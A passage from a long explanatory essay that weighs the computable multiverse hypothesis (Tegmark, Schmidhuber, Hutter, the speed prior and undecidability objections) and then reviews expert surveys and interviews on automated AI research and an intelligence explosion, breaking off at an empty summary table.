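So far the argument covers all mathematical structures. The computable universe hypothesis narrows them to those whose relations a program can work out in a finite number of steps. Tegmark's main reason for this restriction was a worry that some structures are not properly defined. For example, a program can search for twin primes (pairs of prime numbers that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13) above any given number. It stops when it finds a pair, but if there is none, it searches forever, and nobody knows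 whether the pairs run out. Mathematicians have proved that for some other relations between whole numbers, no program can always give an answer and stop. The restriction rules out universes built on such relations, which might be undefined in places.

Restricting the collection to computable structures also guards against a paradox. A collection that contains every structure might have to contain itself, which can lead to contradictions like the one Bertrand Russell found in the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. Each computable structure can be described in a finite number of bits, but the collection of all such structures needs infinitely many relations, so it is not computable and does not contain itself. In Schmidhuber's version, by contrast, a single program generates the whole ensemble, and inhabitants of some universes may run that program themselves.

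Tegmark also hoped that a smaller multiverse would help explain why the laws of physics are fairly simple, and would make it easier to find a measure. These are reasons to want the restriction to be true, but none is an observation that supports it. He admitted that the restriction might look like a retreat from treating all structures alike, and guessed that the excluded structures are too poorly defined to exist. He also acknowledged that almost every successful theory in physics violates the restriction by using continuous quantities.

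### The shortest total description

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who proposed an early form of digital money, has argued for the whole ensemble from simplicity alone. A complete description of everything is much shorter than a description of one particular universe like ours, so it is simpler to assume that everything exists than that only our universe does. Dai thinks this holds on any definition of simplicity that doesn't explicitly penalise size or resource use. He concludes only that the multiverse deserves a credence too large to ignore. He prefers Tegmark's wider ensemble of mathematical structures, in case some universes are uncomputable.

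How much shorter the ensemble's description is than our universe's depends on whether the apparently random events in our universe are truly random. If they are, a description of our history alone is enormously long. But Schmidhuber himself came to expect that a short and fast program generates them. If he is right, our history also has a short description, and most of the difference in length disappears.

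How much shorter the description becomes also depends on which ensemble we compare with our universe. Tegmark estimated that about 1,000 bits might describe an infinite space with our physical constants, in which every possible starting condition occurs somewhere. That description already omits the details of our own history, which take many bits to specify. Adding universes with different laws could shorten it by at most about 1,000 bits. If each bit halves a hypothesis's credence, even 100 bits would matter a great deal, but a difference of that size may depend on the choice of programming language. The argument from short descriptions therefore supports a multiverse with our laws more securely than one with every computable law.

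### Four claims about universes and computation

People often run together four claims:

- Our universe is computable: a program with unlimited time and memory could generate its exact history.
- Our universe can be simulated: a computer could reproduce its behaviour, at least approximately.
- Our universe is a computation: the events in it are themselves the steps of a computation.
- All computable universes exist.

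A universe could be simulated without being computable, because a simulation may be approximate. Tegmark pointed out that nobody has measured anything in physics to more than about 15 significant digits. A simulation could agree with all those measurements even if no program could compute the exact quantities. A universe could also be computable even if nobody will ever be able to simulate it in full. Zuse estimated that storing one state of our universe would take at least 10<sup>123</sup> bits, and a computer inside our universe could use only part of that universe to store them.

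Being computable is also different from being a computation. Astronomers can compute a planet's orbit, but the planet need not be calculating anything. Zuse's grid is a computation, since its changes of state are all that happens in it. Tegmark's view was that nobody has to run the computation for a universe to exist, and he gave the example of a memory stick. The stick could hold the complete history of a universe, with nothing left to calculate. He found it absurd to suppose that making the stick would bring that universe into existence.

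None of the claims about our own universe implies that the other computable universes exist. If reality were a single grid of Zuse's kind, its history would be computable, a large enough computer could simulate it, and it would be a computation, but there would be only one universe. Conversely, the existence of all computable universes doesn't imply any of those claims, because uncomputable universes might exist too, and ours might be one of them.

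A reasoner needs a further premise to get from the existence of our universe to the existence of every computable one. Schmidhuber's premise, which he stated openly in 1997, is that the ensemble is more attractive from an aesthetic point of view that favours simple explanations. Dai relies on a similar preference for the shortest total description. Tegmark's premise is that mathematical existence is enough for physical existence. It doesn't involve description length, so someone could accept it without preferring short programs.

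Scientists prefer short descriptions when choosing between theories that fit the same observations. Choosing the simplest theory doesn't usually commit them to a vast number of things that nobody can observe. Schmidhuber's program shows how little information it would take to specify every computable universe, but a short program can exist without anything running it.

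## What are the objections to a computable multiverse, and can it be tested?

The most direct objection is that almost every successful theory in physics describes space, time and fields with real numbers. A typical real number has infinitely many digits that follow no pattern, so a program that has to halt can't take one as input. Other objections concern the weights on universes, the place of observers in them, and the step from mathematics to existence. Few observations bear on any of these objections, although Schmidhuber's speed prior leads to some predictions.

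### Continuous quantities and Tegmark's own list

In *The Mathematical Universe*, Tegmark listed the continuum among the challenges and considered it more immediate than the others. His version of the computable multiverse requires every relation in a universe to come from a computation that halts. Real numbers can prevent this even when a program can compute them to any number of digits, as it can with π. If a program is computing the difference between two such numbers and every digit so far is 0, a later digit might not be, so the program can't stop and report that the numbers are equal.

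Tegmark described two ways around the problem. One replaces the real numbers with algebraic numbers, the solutions of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients. The square root of 2 is algebraic because it solves *x*<sup>2</sup> = 2. A program can add, multiply and compare such numbers exactly by working with the equations instead of the digits. But physics also requires integration, which adds up a continuously changing quantity, and the integral of an algebraic function may not be algebraic. For example, 1/*x* is an algebraic function, but its integral is a logarithm, which isn't.

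The other way treats continuity as an approximation. The equations for sound treat air as continuous, and they work because its molecules are so small. Continuous space and fields might likewise be approximations to something discrete. Physicists use discrete grids to approximate their continuous theories, often very accurately. This keeps the computable version possible, but Tegmark conceded that it was far from obvious whether a workable computable theory of physics exists.

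Schmidhuber answered the objection differently, arguing that physicists have only ever manipulated finite strings of symbols, even when they write about real numbers, so there is no evidence that explaining the world requires anything more. But a finite description can describe something continuous, as the short equation of a circle describes infinitely many points. His version of the multiverse is still less exposed to the objection, because it allows programs that run forever and keep producing digits. It can therefore include a universe containing π, though not one that starts with a patternless real number.

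Besides the apparent retreat from treating all mathematical structures alike, Tegmark lists a counting problem. No general method can determine whether two programs define the same structure, so if two programs describe one universe, it is unclear whether to count that universe once or twice. Tegmark noted that a stricter hypothesis, which admits only finite structures, avoids this ambiguity because a program can compare two finite tables.

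### Weights that depend on the computer

A multiverse yields no probabilities without a measure, which determines how much each universe counts. Suppose that the shortest
programs for universes X and Y are 10 and 13 bits long on one universal computer, and that these lengths are reversed on another. If we ignore longer programs, the universal prior gives X eight times the weight of Y on the first computer and one eighth the weight of Y on the second. Nothing in the hypothesis determines which computer to use. Tegmark called this a major concern and saw no obvious candidate for the right encoding.

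The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reviewed Max Tegmark's 2014 book in *This review of Max Tegmark's book also occurs infinitely often*. He asked what fraction of the multiverse consists of worlds that contain nothing but a single cube. To answer, we would have to choose a programming language, decide whether a cube needs faces or only corners and edges, and decide whether two programs for the same cube count as one universe or two. Aaronson took such problems as a sign that the subject had turned from physics into metaphysics.

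The choice of computer matters less, however, as a reasoner makes more predictions. Suppose a reasoner predicts a history one bit at a time, always choosing the bit with more weight among the programs that have been right so far. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and never falls below the weight of the true program. If that program has 200 bits, its weight is 2<sup>−200</sup>, so the reasoner makes at most 200 mistakes, however long the history lasts. Moving to a computer that needs a 1,000-bit translator raises the limit to 1,200. Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, describes results by Solomonoff and Hutter that give similar guarantees when the history includes random events.

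These guarantees help little with a question that arises only once, such as whether the universe will last another trillion years, because the answer could be one of the 1,200 mistakes. They also don't help with Aaronson's cube, because no sequence of observations would ever correct a wrong answer.

In a discussion under *Our Mathematical Universe*, his review of the same book, the physicist and mathematician Peter Woit objected to another possible measure, which counts all structures equally. He argued that it would favour complicated structures, because there are more of them, whereas the laws of physics are remarkably simple. Weighting by program length avoids this result, but anyone who chooses that measure because our laws are simple can't then claim that simplicity as a successful prediction.

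Calculating the weights is a further problem, since no program can compute the universal prior exactly. Running more programs gives a total that rises towards the prior, but nobody can tell how far below it the total still is. The speed prior is computable, but Filan, Leike and Hutter (2016) found in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* that their variant takes doubly exponential time. If a string of *n* bits needed 2 to the power of 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps, a string of ten bits would need about 10<sup>308</sup>. These limits make the weights hard to use, but the weights could exist even if nobody can calculate them.

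### The cost of finding the observer

A very short program can print the whole numbers in binary, one after another (1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on). This sequence contains every finite string of bits, so if the history of our universe is finite, a complete digital film of it appears somewhere in the output. Hutter (2010), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, used this example to show that a theory can contain a perfect description of our universe and still predict nothing, because the output also contains every possible continuation of the film so far.

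Hutter's remedy is to charge a theory for finding the observer. One program, *q*, generates the world, and another, *s*, extracts an observer's experiences from it. Among all the pairs that reproduce the observations made so far, he chooses the pair with the smallest

$$\text{Length}(q) + \text{Length}(s)$$

and uses it to predict what the observer will see next.

Picking out one person within our universe takes about 111 bits, far fewer than the 160,000 bits (20,000 bytes) that Hutter guessed a program for known physics would take. He estimated that about 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> stars have ever existed, so 75 bits are enough to pick out the Sun. Picking out the Earth among eight planets takes another 3 bits, and picking out one person among seven billion takes 33. The table below uses these figures, along with invented lengths of 1,000 bits for the program that runs all computable universes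 and 100 bits for the one that lists all numbers. The last row uses Tegmark's rough figure of 10<sup>100</sup> bits for a description of the world we observe. The table leaves out random events.

| Theory | Bits for the world | Bits to find the observer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One universe with known physics | 160,000 | 111 | 160,111 |
| All computable universes | 1,000 | 160,111 | 161,111 |
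| All finite strings | 100 | About 10<sup>100</sup> | About 10<sup>100</sup> |

The computable multiverse looks far simpler than a single universe in the first column of numbers, but it loses that advantage in the total because we have to specify our universe's program to find ourselves in it, and that program is as long as the conventional theory. Hutter concluded that the multiverse alone is a theory of nothing, and that combined with a conventional theory it is nearly as good as that theory, but slightly longer.

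His rule doesn't penalise a universe merely for being large. When astronomers put the Sun at the centre of their model, they needed 3 bits to specify which planet we live on, but they no longer needed most of the older model's complicated machinery.

A defender of the multiverse can object that the information needed to locate an observer isn't part of the world's complexity, so it shouldn't count against a theory of what exists. Leaving it out would restore the argument from simplicity, but it would also favour an even shorter theory, the list of all finite strings. If a theory is meant to predict what people will observe, it is hard to avoid counting this information.

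Tegmark answered a related complaint, that such a multiverse permits anything, including universes where water turns into wine. He pointed out that people can imagine many things that have no mathematical definition, and those things need not exist anywhere. The known laws of physics already allow water to turn into wine, but with a probability so tiny that nobody will see it. He also doubted that such events are common in any universe regular enough for observers to evolve. However, "common" has no clear meaning here without a measure.

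### Observers who exist for a moment

In a universe that is large enough and lasts long enough, particles moving at random will occasionally form a working brain. Physicists call this a Boltzmann brain, after Ludwig Boltzmann, who suggested that our orderly surroundings might be a random fluctuation. Small fluctuations are far more frequent than large ones, so a single brain with false memories should form much more often than a whole planet with a real past. If the random motion continues forever, most observers with memories like ours would be brief fluctuations. They would have no reason to trust their memories, including those of the evidence for physics. The physicist Sean Carroll argued in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (2017) that nobody could have good reason to believe a theory with this consequence, even if it were true.

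Weights based on description length favour ordinary observers, even though the computable multiverse includes every computable universe that produces such brains. Even if 1,000 bits were enough to describe a momentary brain completely, which is far too few, random matter would form it in only about one place out of 2<sup>1000</sup>. The weights for all places in that universe add up to at most 1, so all copies of the brain together should get a weight of about 2<sup>−1000</sup>, compared with 2<sup>−111</sup> for one person found by Hutter's method. The speed prior also gives very little weight to histories long enough for such a brain to be likely.

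This reply works only if description length is the right basis for the weights. Someone who counts every observer equally gets a different answer, or none if there are infinitely many observers of both kinds. Cosmologists face the same measure problem in theories with a single set of basic laws. Tegmark argued that the problem could hardly rule out his multiverse while cosmologists had not solved it for simpler multiverses.

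### Whether a perfect description is the thing described

The objections so far would matter even if mathematical existence were the same as physical existence, as Tegmark holds. Jannes (2009), in *Some comments on "The Mathematical Universe"*, disputes that they are the same. Jannes argues that the external reality Tegmark starts from can only mean a world someone could in principle observe, yet Tegmark ends with a purely mathematical one. Tegmark answers that analysing the mathematical structure would recover what its inhabitants observe, although he claimed to have taken only the first steps towards showing how.

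Jannes's physical example compares two oscillators. A weight on an ideal spring takes the same time for every swing, however wide, while a pendulum takes longer over wider swings. Physicists can describe either system with two new variables, the energy, which stays constant, and another that increases at the same rate as time. Both systems then obey the same equations. Jannes concludes that the mathematics does not capture all of the physical content.

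But the new variables leave out how the oscillator relates to anything else, such as the ruler that measures the width of its swing. A description of the whole universe would include the ruler and would distinguish the two systems. Jannes also notes that such a change of variables usually doesn't exist in two or more dimensions. His example shows that a mathematical description of an isolated part can omit physical differences, which is weaker than the conclusion he needs.

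He also challenges Tegmark's assumption that aliens or supercomputers would understand the same mathematics. The non-human minds we know offer little support for it. Chimpanzees can learn to add digits, and one parrot apparently grasped something like zero, but no animal has shown a command of advanced mathematics. This is weak evidence either way, because a structure's relations could be independent of humans even if no other species could understand them. Jannes doesn't call any of his arguments conclusive.

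Aaronson accepts that the world may correspond exactly to a mathematical structure, but doesn't accept that it *is* one. In a comment on Aaronson's review, Tegmark repeated his point that nobody could observe any property of the world beyond its mathematical ones. Even if Tegmark is right about our universe, his claim that other universes exist still depends on a separate premise, that anything that exists mathematically also exists physically.

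### What the hypothesis predicts

Tegmark predicts that physicists will keep finding mathematical regularities in nature. Woit replies that the prediction follows from the idea that physical laws are mathematical, and has nothing to do with other universes. Jannes would expect the same discoveries if mathematics were a flexible language that people had developed, since economists and demographers also find new uses for old equations. If another regularity is 95% likely whether or not the multiverse exists, finding one should not change how probable we think the multiverse is.

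In his book, Tegmark proposed a more specific test. Suppose physicists found that life is possible under our laws for a narrow range of constants, but found no such range under other kinds of laws. This would be surprising if every universe obeyed our laws, but less so if universes existed with every kind of law, because we could find ourselves only where life is possible. Woit objects that the argument needs a measure over all mathematical structures, which nobody has. Aaronson adds that Tegmark can count simple laws as evidence for a mathematical universe and arbitrary ones as evidence of observer selection. I think Woit and Aaronson are right that the multiverse currently makes no distinctive prediction, though it might make one if somebody justified a measure.

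Evidence of uncomputable physics would count against the claim that our universe is computable, but it would be hard to recognise. For example, a crystal might glow if a given program eventually halts and stay dark if it runs forever. No program can give the right answer in every case. But if mathematicians could check each of the crystal's answers with a proof, a program that searched through all possible proofs would eventually give the same answers. A list of checked observations could therefore never refute computability on its own. The evidence would have to come from a very successful theory that needed uncomputable quantities and had no computable alternative.

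### The speed prior's predictions

The speed prior leads to bolder predictions, such as Schmidhuber's limit on how much older our universe is likely to grow. Each phase of his FAST schedule takes about twice as long as the last and has half the weight, so a history has at most a 1/2 chance of continuing into the next phase and at most a 1/8 chance of continuing through the next three, which would take about eight times the computing time. If each year of our universe takes equally long to compute, the universe therefore has at most a 1/8 chance of reaching eight times its current age, or about 110 billion years.

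If later years take longer to compute, reaching that age is even less likely. But the inference fails if the early years took much longer to compute than later ones. Suppose the first 14 billion years took 1,000 hours to compute and the next 14 billion would take one hour. Doubling the universe's age would then add only 0.1% to the computing time, and the speed prior would give no reason to expect an early end.

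Schmidhuber acknowledged that nobody could verify this prediction. If the universe's chance of reaching a given multiple of its present age is one divided by that multiple, its chance of surviving another billion years is about 93%, so surviving that long would barely count against the speed prior.

His prediction that large-scale quantum computing will not work well is easier to test. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in combinations of 0 and 1. An ordinary computer normally simulates *n* qubits by keeping track of 2<sup>*n*</sup> numbers. For 300 qubits, that is about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>, far more than the number of atoms in the visible universe. If an ordinary program generates our universe, it has to do this work, or something equivalent, whenever somebody runs a large quantum calculation. The speed prior assigns lower probability to histories that take longer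 to compute, so it favours those in which such machines fail.

The evidence from quantum computing is mixed. *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024) reports that Google used 101 physical qubits to store one protected qubit, and that each step up in the size of the code roughly halved the error rate. Engineers need this result to build large quantum computers. But an ordinary computer can efficiently simulate an idealised version of the experiment, so the program behind our universe would have needed little extra time to compute it.

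Google's other test of the same chip, Willow, is harder to reconcile with Schmidhuber's view. Google said Willow took less than five minutes to do a calculation that would take one of the fastest supercomputers 10<sup>25</sup> years. If so, computing our universe has already required some very long calculations. However, such estimates depend on the best method anyone has found for ordinary computers. Google said in 2019 that an earlier calculation would take a supercomputer 10,000 years, and other researchers later did it in hours. The outputs are also noisy, and at this size nobody can check them directly.

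Breaking widely used encryption would be a clearer test. Craig Gidney of Google estimated in 2025 that a machine with just under a million noisy qubits could factor a 2,048-bit number in less than a week. No publicly known quantum computer had done this by October 2026, so Schmidhuber's prediction has not clearly failed. Even success would not conclusively refute him, because nobody has proved that ordinary computers lack a fast factoring method. If one exists, the program behind our universe could use it.

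In the recorded lecture *Speed Prior*, from Serious Science, Schmidhuber accepted that machines for simulating quantum systems might work well, and limited his prediction to general-purpose quantum computers of the kind that could break codes. This narrower prediction is harder to refute. It is also difficult to reconcile with his reason for it, because the known methods for simulating many quantum systems on ordinary computers also take exponentially long.

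The speed prior also leads Schmidhuber to expect that a short and fast program generates apparently random events, such as the decay of a neutron. He calls this prediction "verifiable but not necessarily falsifiable" within a time fixed in advance. Finding the pattern would be a remarkable success, but researchers could fail to find it even if it exists, because the output of a short program can look random, as the digits of π do.

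A failed prediction would count against the speed prior, but not necessarily against other versions of the computable multiverse. The universal prior ignores running time, so it gives no reason to expect quantum computers to fail, and in Tegmark's version nobody has to run the universes. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.1 in a computable multiverse with the speed prior, 0.1 in one with some other measure, and 0.8 in no computable multiverse. They think large quantum computers have a 1% chance of working in the first case and a 90% chance in the other two. If the machines work, their credence in the speed prior version should fall to about 0.001, but their credence in a computable multiverse of any kind should fall only from 0.2 to about 0.11.

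### Does undecidability rule out a computable universe?

Some physicists claim that logic settles the matter without any experiment. Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, argue as follows:

1. A final theory of physics would be a set of axioms from which calculations generate space, time and everything in them.
2. Gödel's incompleteness theorem says that a consistent system of this kind, if it includes arithmetic, leaves some true statements unprovable. Theorems by Alfred Tarski and Gregory Chaitin set related limits.
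3. So some facts about reality lie beyond any algorithm, and a complete theory needs a non-algorithmic kind of understanding.
4. A simulation is an algorithm, so our universe can't be one.

Step 3 doesn't follow from step 2, so the argument doesn't show that no program could generate our universe, or that our universe lies outside the computable multiverse. John Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. These cells can be arranged into a universal computer, so no general method can tell whether a given starting pattern will eventually die out. Yet any laptop can work out each successive state of a finite pattern. A program can therefore generate every event in such a world even though no general method can answer some questions about its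 whole future.

The title of a reply, *Provability vs. Execution* (2025), names this distinction between proving what a program will eventually do and running it. To defend step 3, Faizal and colleagues would need a physical event that depends on the answer to an undecidable question. They cite a proof that no general method can determine whether certain idealised materials have a gap between their lowest energy and the next. But the proof concerns infinitely large materials, and a program can calculate the energies of any finite sample in the model to any required accuracy.

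The appeal to non-algorithmic understanding resembles an argument by the physicist Roger Penrose, who held that people can see the truth of statements that a formal system can't prove. Tegmark replied that beings in a computable universe can talk about uncomputable things without making their universe uncomputable, since a program can print Gödel's theorem. People can recognise that an unprovable Gödel statement is true only if they know that the system is consistent, and no one has shown that human mathematicians have a reliable, non-algorithmic way of knowing this.

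The physicist David Wolpert reached a different result in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (2025). He assumed that a Turing machine can compute any physical process, and used the logician Stephen Kleene's theorem that a program can obtain and use a copy of its own code. From these he showed that it is mathematically possible for a universe to contain a computer that simulates that universe, including the computer itself. People in such a universe could be running the simulation they live in. Wolpert's proof doesn't give a probability that we are in this situation. It also assumes that physics is computable, which Faizal and colleagues deny, so the case against their argument rests on the gap between steps 2 and 3.

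## Which parts of the two hypotheses do experts accept, and which do they dispute?

In surveys and interviews, most AI researchers accept that AI could help to improve itself and would eventually speed up technology. They disagree about whether this would happen within a few years. Surveys of philosophers and physicists cover other kinds of multiverse, and only a few published authors defend the computable one. Nobody has seen AI research fully automated or observed another universe, so these opinions are weak evidence about who is right, but they help to identify which premises need defending.

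### A sceptical panel and a worried paper

In 2008 and 2009, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell University described its work in a 2012 chapter. The members were generally sceptical of an intelligence explosion. Thorstad quotes their complaint about a tendency to "dwell on radical long-term outcomes of AI research" and overlook more immediate opportunities and problems. Because the panel was a discussion among invited researchers, it doesn't show how widely the field shared their scepticism.

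Horvitz also co-wrote the 2026 paper in which Chan and colleagues urge governments to prepare for an intelligence explosion. His 21 co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. Horvitz hasn't necessarily reversed his view. Chan and colleagues write that the possibility deserves serious attention and call the evidence preliminary, so someone who gives an explosion a 10% chance could sign the paper. The evidence had also changed. According to Chan and colleagues, the best AI systems could complete only seconds-long AI research tasks in 2023, but by 2026 they could complete some that take experts hours or days.

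We can't tell how common a view is from a paper's author list, because people who disagree with the paper don't sign it. To find out, we need surveys that include people who might disagree.

### Twenty-five interviews

In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had previously worked at one. Nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or for nonprofits.

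Twenty of the 25 people interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Sixteen expressed doubts that growth would become explosive, because of technical constraints, so at least 11 must have expressed both views. The two views are compatible because calling an event a severe risk doesn't mean forecasting that it will happen.

Almost all participants accepted that AI might improve itself recursively. The paper gives two slightly different counts. In one place, all but one participant acknowledged the possibility, and in another, two clearly dismissed it. Participants disagreed more about the obstacles. Eleven mentioned computing power as a possible limit and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the first to be harder for AI. Two participants thought AI could easily produce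 ideas but would struggle to tell the good ones from the bad.

Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers were. Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated research through gradual improvements, while academics more often expected obstacles that would require a conceptual breakthrough.

Company researchers may know more because they can use unreleased systems, and one described watching earlier objections turn out to be false. This advantage could grow, since 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to keep more of the best coding and research systems for internal use. But companies also need to impress investors, and people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join them. Academics face the opposite pressure. One PhD student said that anyone who raised the subject in a university risked looking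 like a crackpot. The interviews don't show how much of the divide comes from better information and how much from these pressures.

The sample is also too small and selective to represent the discipline, and Field and colleagues do not claim to have measured a consensus. They found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops, and ten through professional contacts and recommendations. People who dismiss the idea are less likely to spend an hour discussing it, although the interviewers did look for people who would disagree. Five of the nine academics were PhD students, so differences in experience could explain part of the gap between academics and company researchers. One author alone devised the categories for the answers, and an AI model, Claude, sorted the participants into groups for the charts.

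### How likely is the argument to be right?

Larger samples come from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences and journals four times since 2016. For AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 2,778 researchers responded, or 15% of those whose email addresses worked. Each participant received one of three questions about an intelligence explosion. One of these presented an argument with two steps:

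1. If AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI.
2. In less than five years, this feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast.

The question was how likely this argument was to be "broadly correct", and 299 people answered it.

| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of respondents |
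|---|---|
| 81–100% | 9% |
| 61–80% | 20% |
| 41–60% | 24% |
| 21–40% | 24% |
| 0–20% | 23% |

Of the respondents, 47% chose one of the two lowest bands, 24% called the chance about even, and 29% chose one of the two highest bands. The just over half who put the chance above 40% include those who called it about even, so they did not all accept the argument. If everyone's credence was in the middle of their band, the average was about 44%.

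This division has been stable. The share above 40% was 51% in 2016 and 54% in 2022, as AI Impacts reported, and 53% in 2023. With 299 answers, random sampling alone could move the 2023 figure by about six percentage points either way. Over the same period, researchers came to expect sooner that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The year by which they gave this a 50% chance of happening moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2047 in the 2023 one, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the surveys. They were hardly more inclined, though, to think that an explosion would follow.

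How readily experts accept the argument depends greatly on its wording. The second step is only that the feedback loop *could* speed up progress, which is easier to accept than a claim that it would. The argument also begins with "if", so a respondent could think it correct and still doubt that AI will ever do nearly all research. But it is more demanding in one way than the definition of an explosion as years of AI progress compressed into months, because it concerns technology in general. A researcher who expected AI to improve extremely fast but laboratories and factories to lag behind might well have rejected the argument.

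The other two questions were about what would happen once such machines existed. Among 298 people, the median estimate was a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years, and an 80% chance that it would within thirty. A separate group of 282 gave median estimates of 10% for machines vastly better (or vastly cheaper) than people at every profession within two years, and 60% within thirty.

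Researchers disagree more about how soon machine intelligence would transform technology than about whether it would. An earlier survey, Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), similarly reported that experts expected superintelligence less than thirty years after human-level AI. Progress could be fairly gradual over that period, so expecting superintelligence doesn't necessarily mean expecting an intelligence explosion.

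Thorstad describes support among AI researchers as "a nontrivial minority". The difference between that and "an even chance" also depends on which claim is being judged. Thorstad thinks it should be uncontroversial that machines will not quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, but technology could speed up tenfold without any single machine being that intelligent.

### Who answers, and which version of the question they get

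AI Impacts tried to limit selection effects by paying participants and by inviting authors regardless of their interest in the future of AI, but 85% of those it reached did not respond. If only 30% of these nonrespondents would have given the argument more than a 40% chance of being right, the share among everyone invited would be about a third instead of just over half. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were also less likely to take part, at 69% of the average rate.

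The surveys could be biased in either direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that they may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. But frontier companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts uses to find respondents, so the surveys may include too few of the people who were least sceptical in the interviews.

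Similar questions can also get very different answers. In the 2023 survey, some participants estimated when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others were asked the same about every *occupation*. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. An occupation is roughly a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they are 69 years apart. Different phrasing might also have changed the share of participants, 53%, who found the explosion argument at least about as likely as not.

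In September 2026, AI Impacts published another survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The researchers had answered in December 2024, before most of the evidence that AI was speeding up research appeared. Portfolio reports a response rate of 10% and a new forecast of 2042 for when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Neither AI Impacts' announcement nor Portfolio's report gives new figures for the explosion argument.

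### More recent views

In a small, more recent poll from October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 people who had published on AI when recursive self-improvement would arrive. In recursive self-improvement, a system helps to create a better version of itself, which can continue the process with little human help. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that about 26% thought it already existed, 21% expected it within two years, 35% expected it to take between three and 25 years, and 2.9% thought it would never happen.

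The respondents probably disagreed about what "recursive self-improvement" means as well as about the facts. Coding agents already help build their successors. One person might count that as recursive self-improvement, while another might require a system that also chooses what to research. Respondents who said yes could still have rejected an intelligence explosion.

Forecasts of AI's abilities concern an earlier step, whether AI will be able to do the research at all. In spring 2026, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gave a 50% chance that by 2030 AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person eight hours. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, were less cautious than the experts and expected this by 2028.

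Some prominent authors have since come to expect faster progress. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz describes how the forecasters at the AI Futures Project and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano revised their views after METR's report on Anthropic. Christiano expected very rapid progress very soon and called for a pause. Mowshowitz thought there was a somewhat less than 50% chance that AI able to fully automate AI research would arrive in 2027, and he warned that others were treating a possibility as the expected outcome. These authors follow the evidence closely, but they had all chosen to write about this subject, so we can't infer from their changes of mind how the wider field has moved.

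### Other multiverses, other votes

The surveys closest to the computable multiverse concern physical constants and quantum mechanics. In 2020, Chalmers and his fellow philosopher David Bourget surveyed 1,785 philosophers for PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy. One question asked what explains cosmological fine-tuning, the apparent fact that life could not exist if some constants of physics were slightly different. About 15% accepted or leaned towards a multiverse, 17% favoured design, 32% thought the constants simply have these values, and 22% denied there was any fine-tuning. Most philosophers are not cosmologists, so these shares are weak evidence of what specialists think.

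Physicists also disagree about whether quantum mechanics implies many worlds. In 2025, the journal *Nature* emailed more than 15,000 researchers who had published on quantum mechanics and received over 1,100 replies. About 15% preferred the many-worlds interpretation, and 36% preferred the Copenhagen interpretation, which does not require other worlds. Fewer than one in ten researchers replied, and those with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply.

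Someone who voted for either kind of multiverse could still reject the computable one. To explain fine-tuning, a multiverse needs enough universes with different constants, but they can all obey the same basic laws. The computable multiverse includes universes that this explanation doesn't need, such as one that consists only of a grid of cells following Conway's Game of Life. The constants could also be real numbers that no program can produce, in which case a multiverse that explains fine-tuning would contain uncomputable universes.

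A physicist can also accept many worlds without accepting the computable multiverse, because the branches all follow the same quantum laws and believing in them doesn't require believing in any other universes. Conversely, someone who agrees with Schmidhuber that a short program determines apparently random quantum events could accept that every computable universe exists and still reject the many-worlds interpretation. The 15% is therefore neither a lower nor an upper limit on support for the computable multiverse among physicists.

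Neither survey asked whether every computable universe exists. The nearest question in the PhilPapers survey was about possible worlds, the ways things could have been. About 5% of philosophers took them to be concrete, as David Lewis did when he argued that every possible world is as real as ours. If every computable history is possible, Lewis's view implies that every computable universe exists. But his view is much broader, so a person could reject it and still believe in the computable universes alone.

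Another premise of Tegmark's argument for the multiverse is a stronger version of Platonism, the view that abstract objects such as numbers exist. In the same survey, about 38% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards Platonism, and 42% favoured nominalism, which denies it. But a Platonist can hold that the number 7 exists without holding that any mathematical structure is a physical universe with people in it.

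Most of the evidence about expert opinion on the computable multiverse comes from the published arguments of Schmidhuber, Tegmark, Dai and a handful of critics. These are too few people to show what most physicists think, and many physicists may have no opinion.

### The component claims

The table gives each claim within the two hypotheses one of three labels. A claim is "widely accepted" if a large majority of respondents agreed with it, if the median respondent thought it very likely, or if published authors raise no serious objection. It is "held by few" if only a small minority of respondents or a few published authors support it, and "disputed" otherwise. "Published positions" means that none of the surveys above covered the claim, so its label is less certain.

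| Hypothesis | Claim | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
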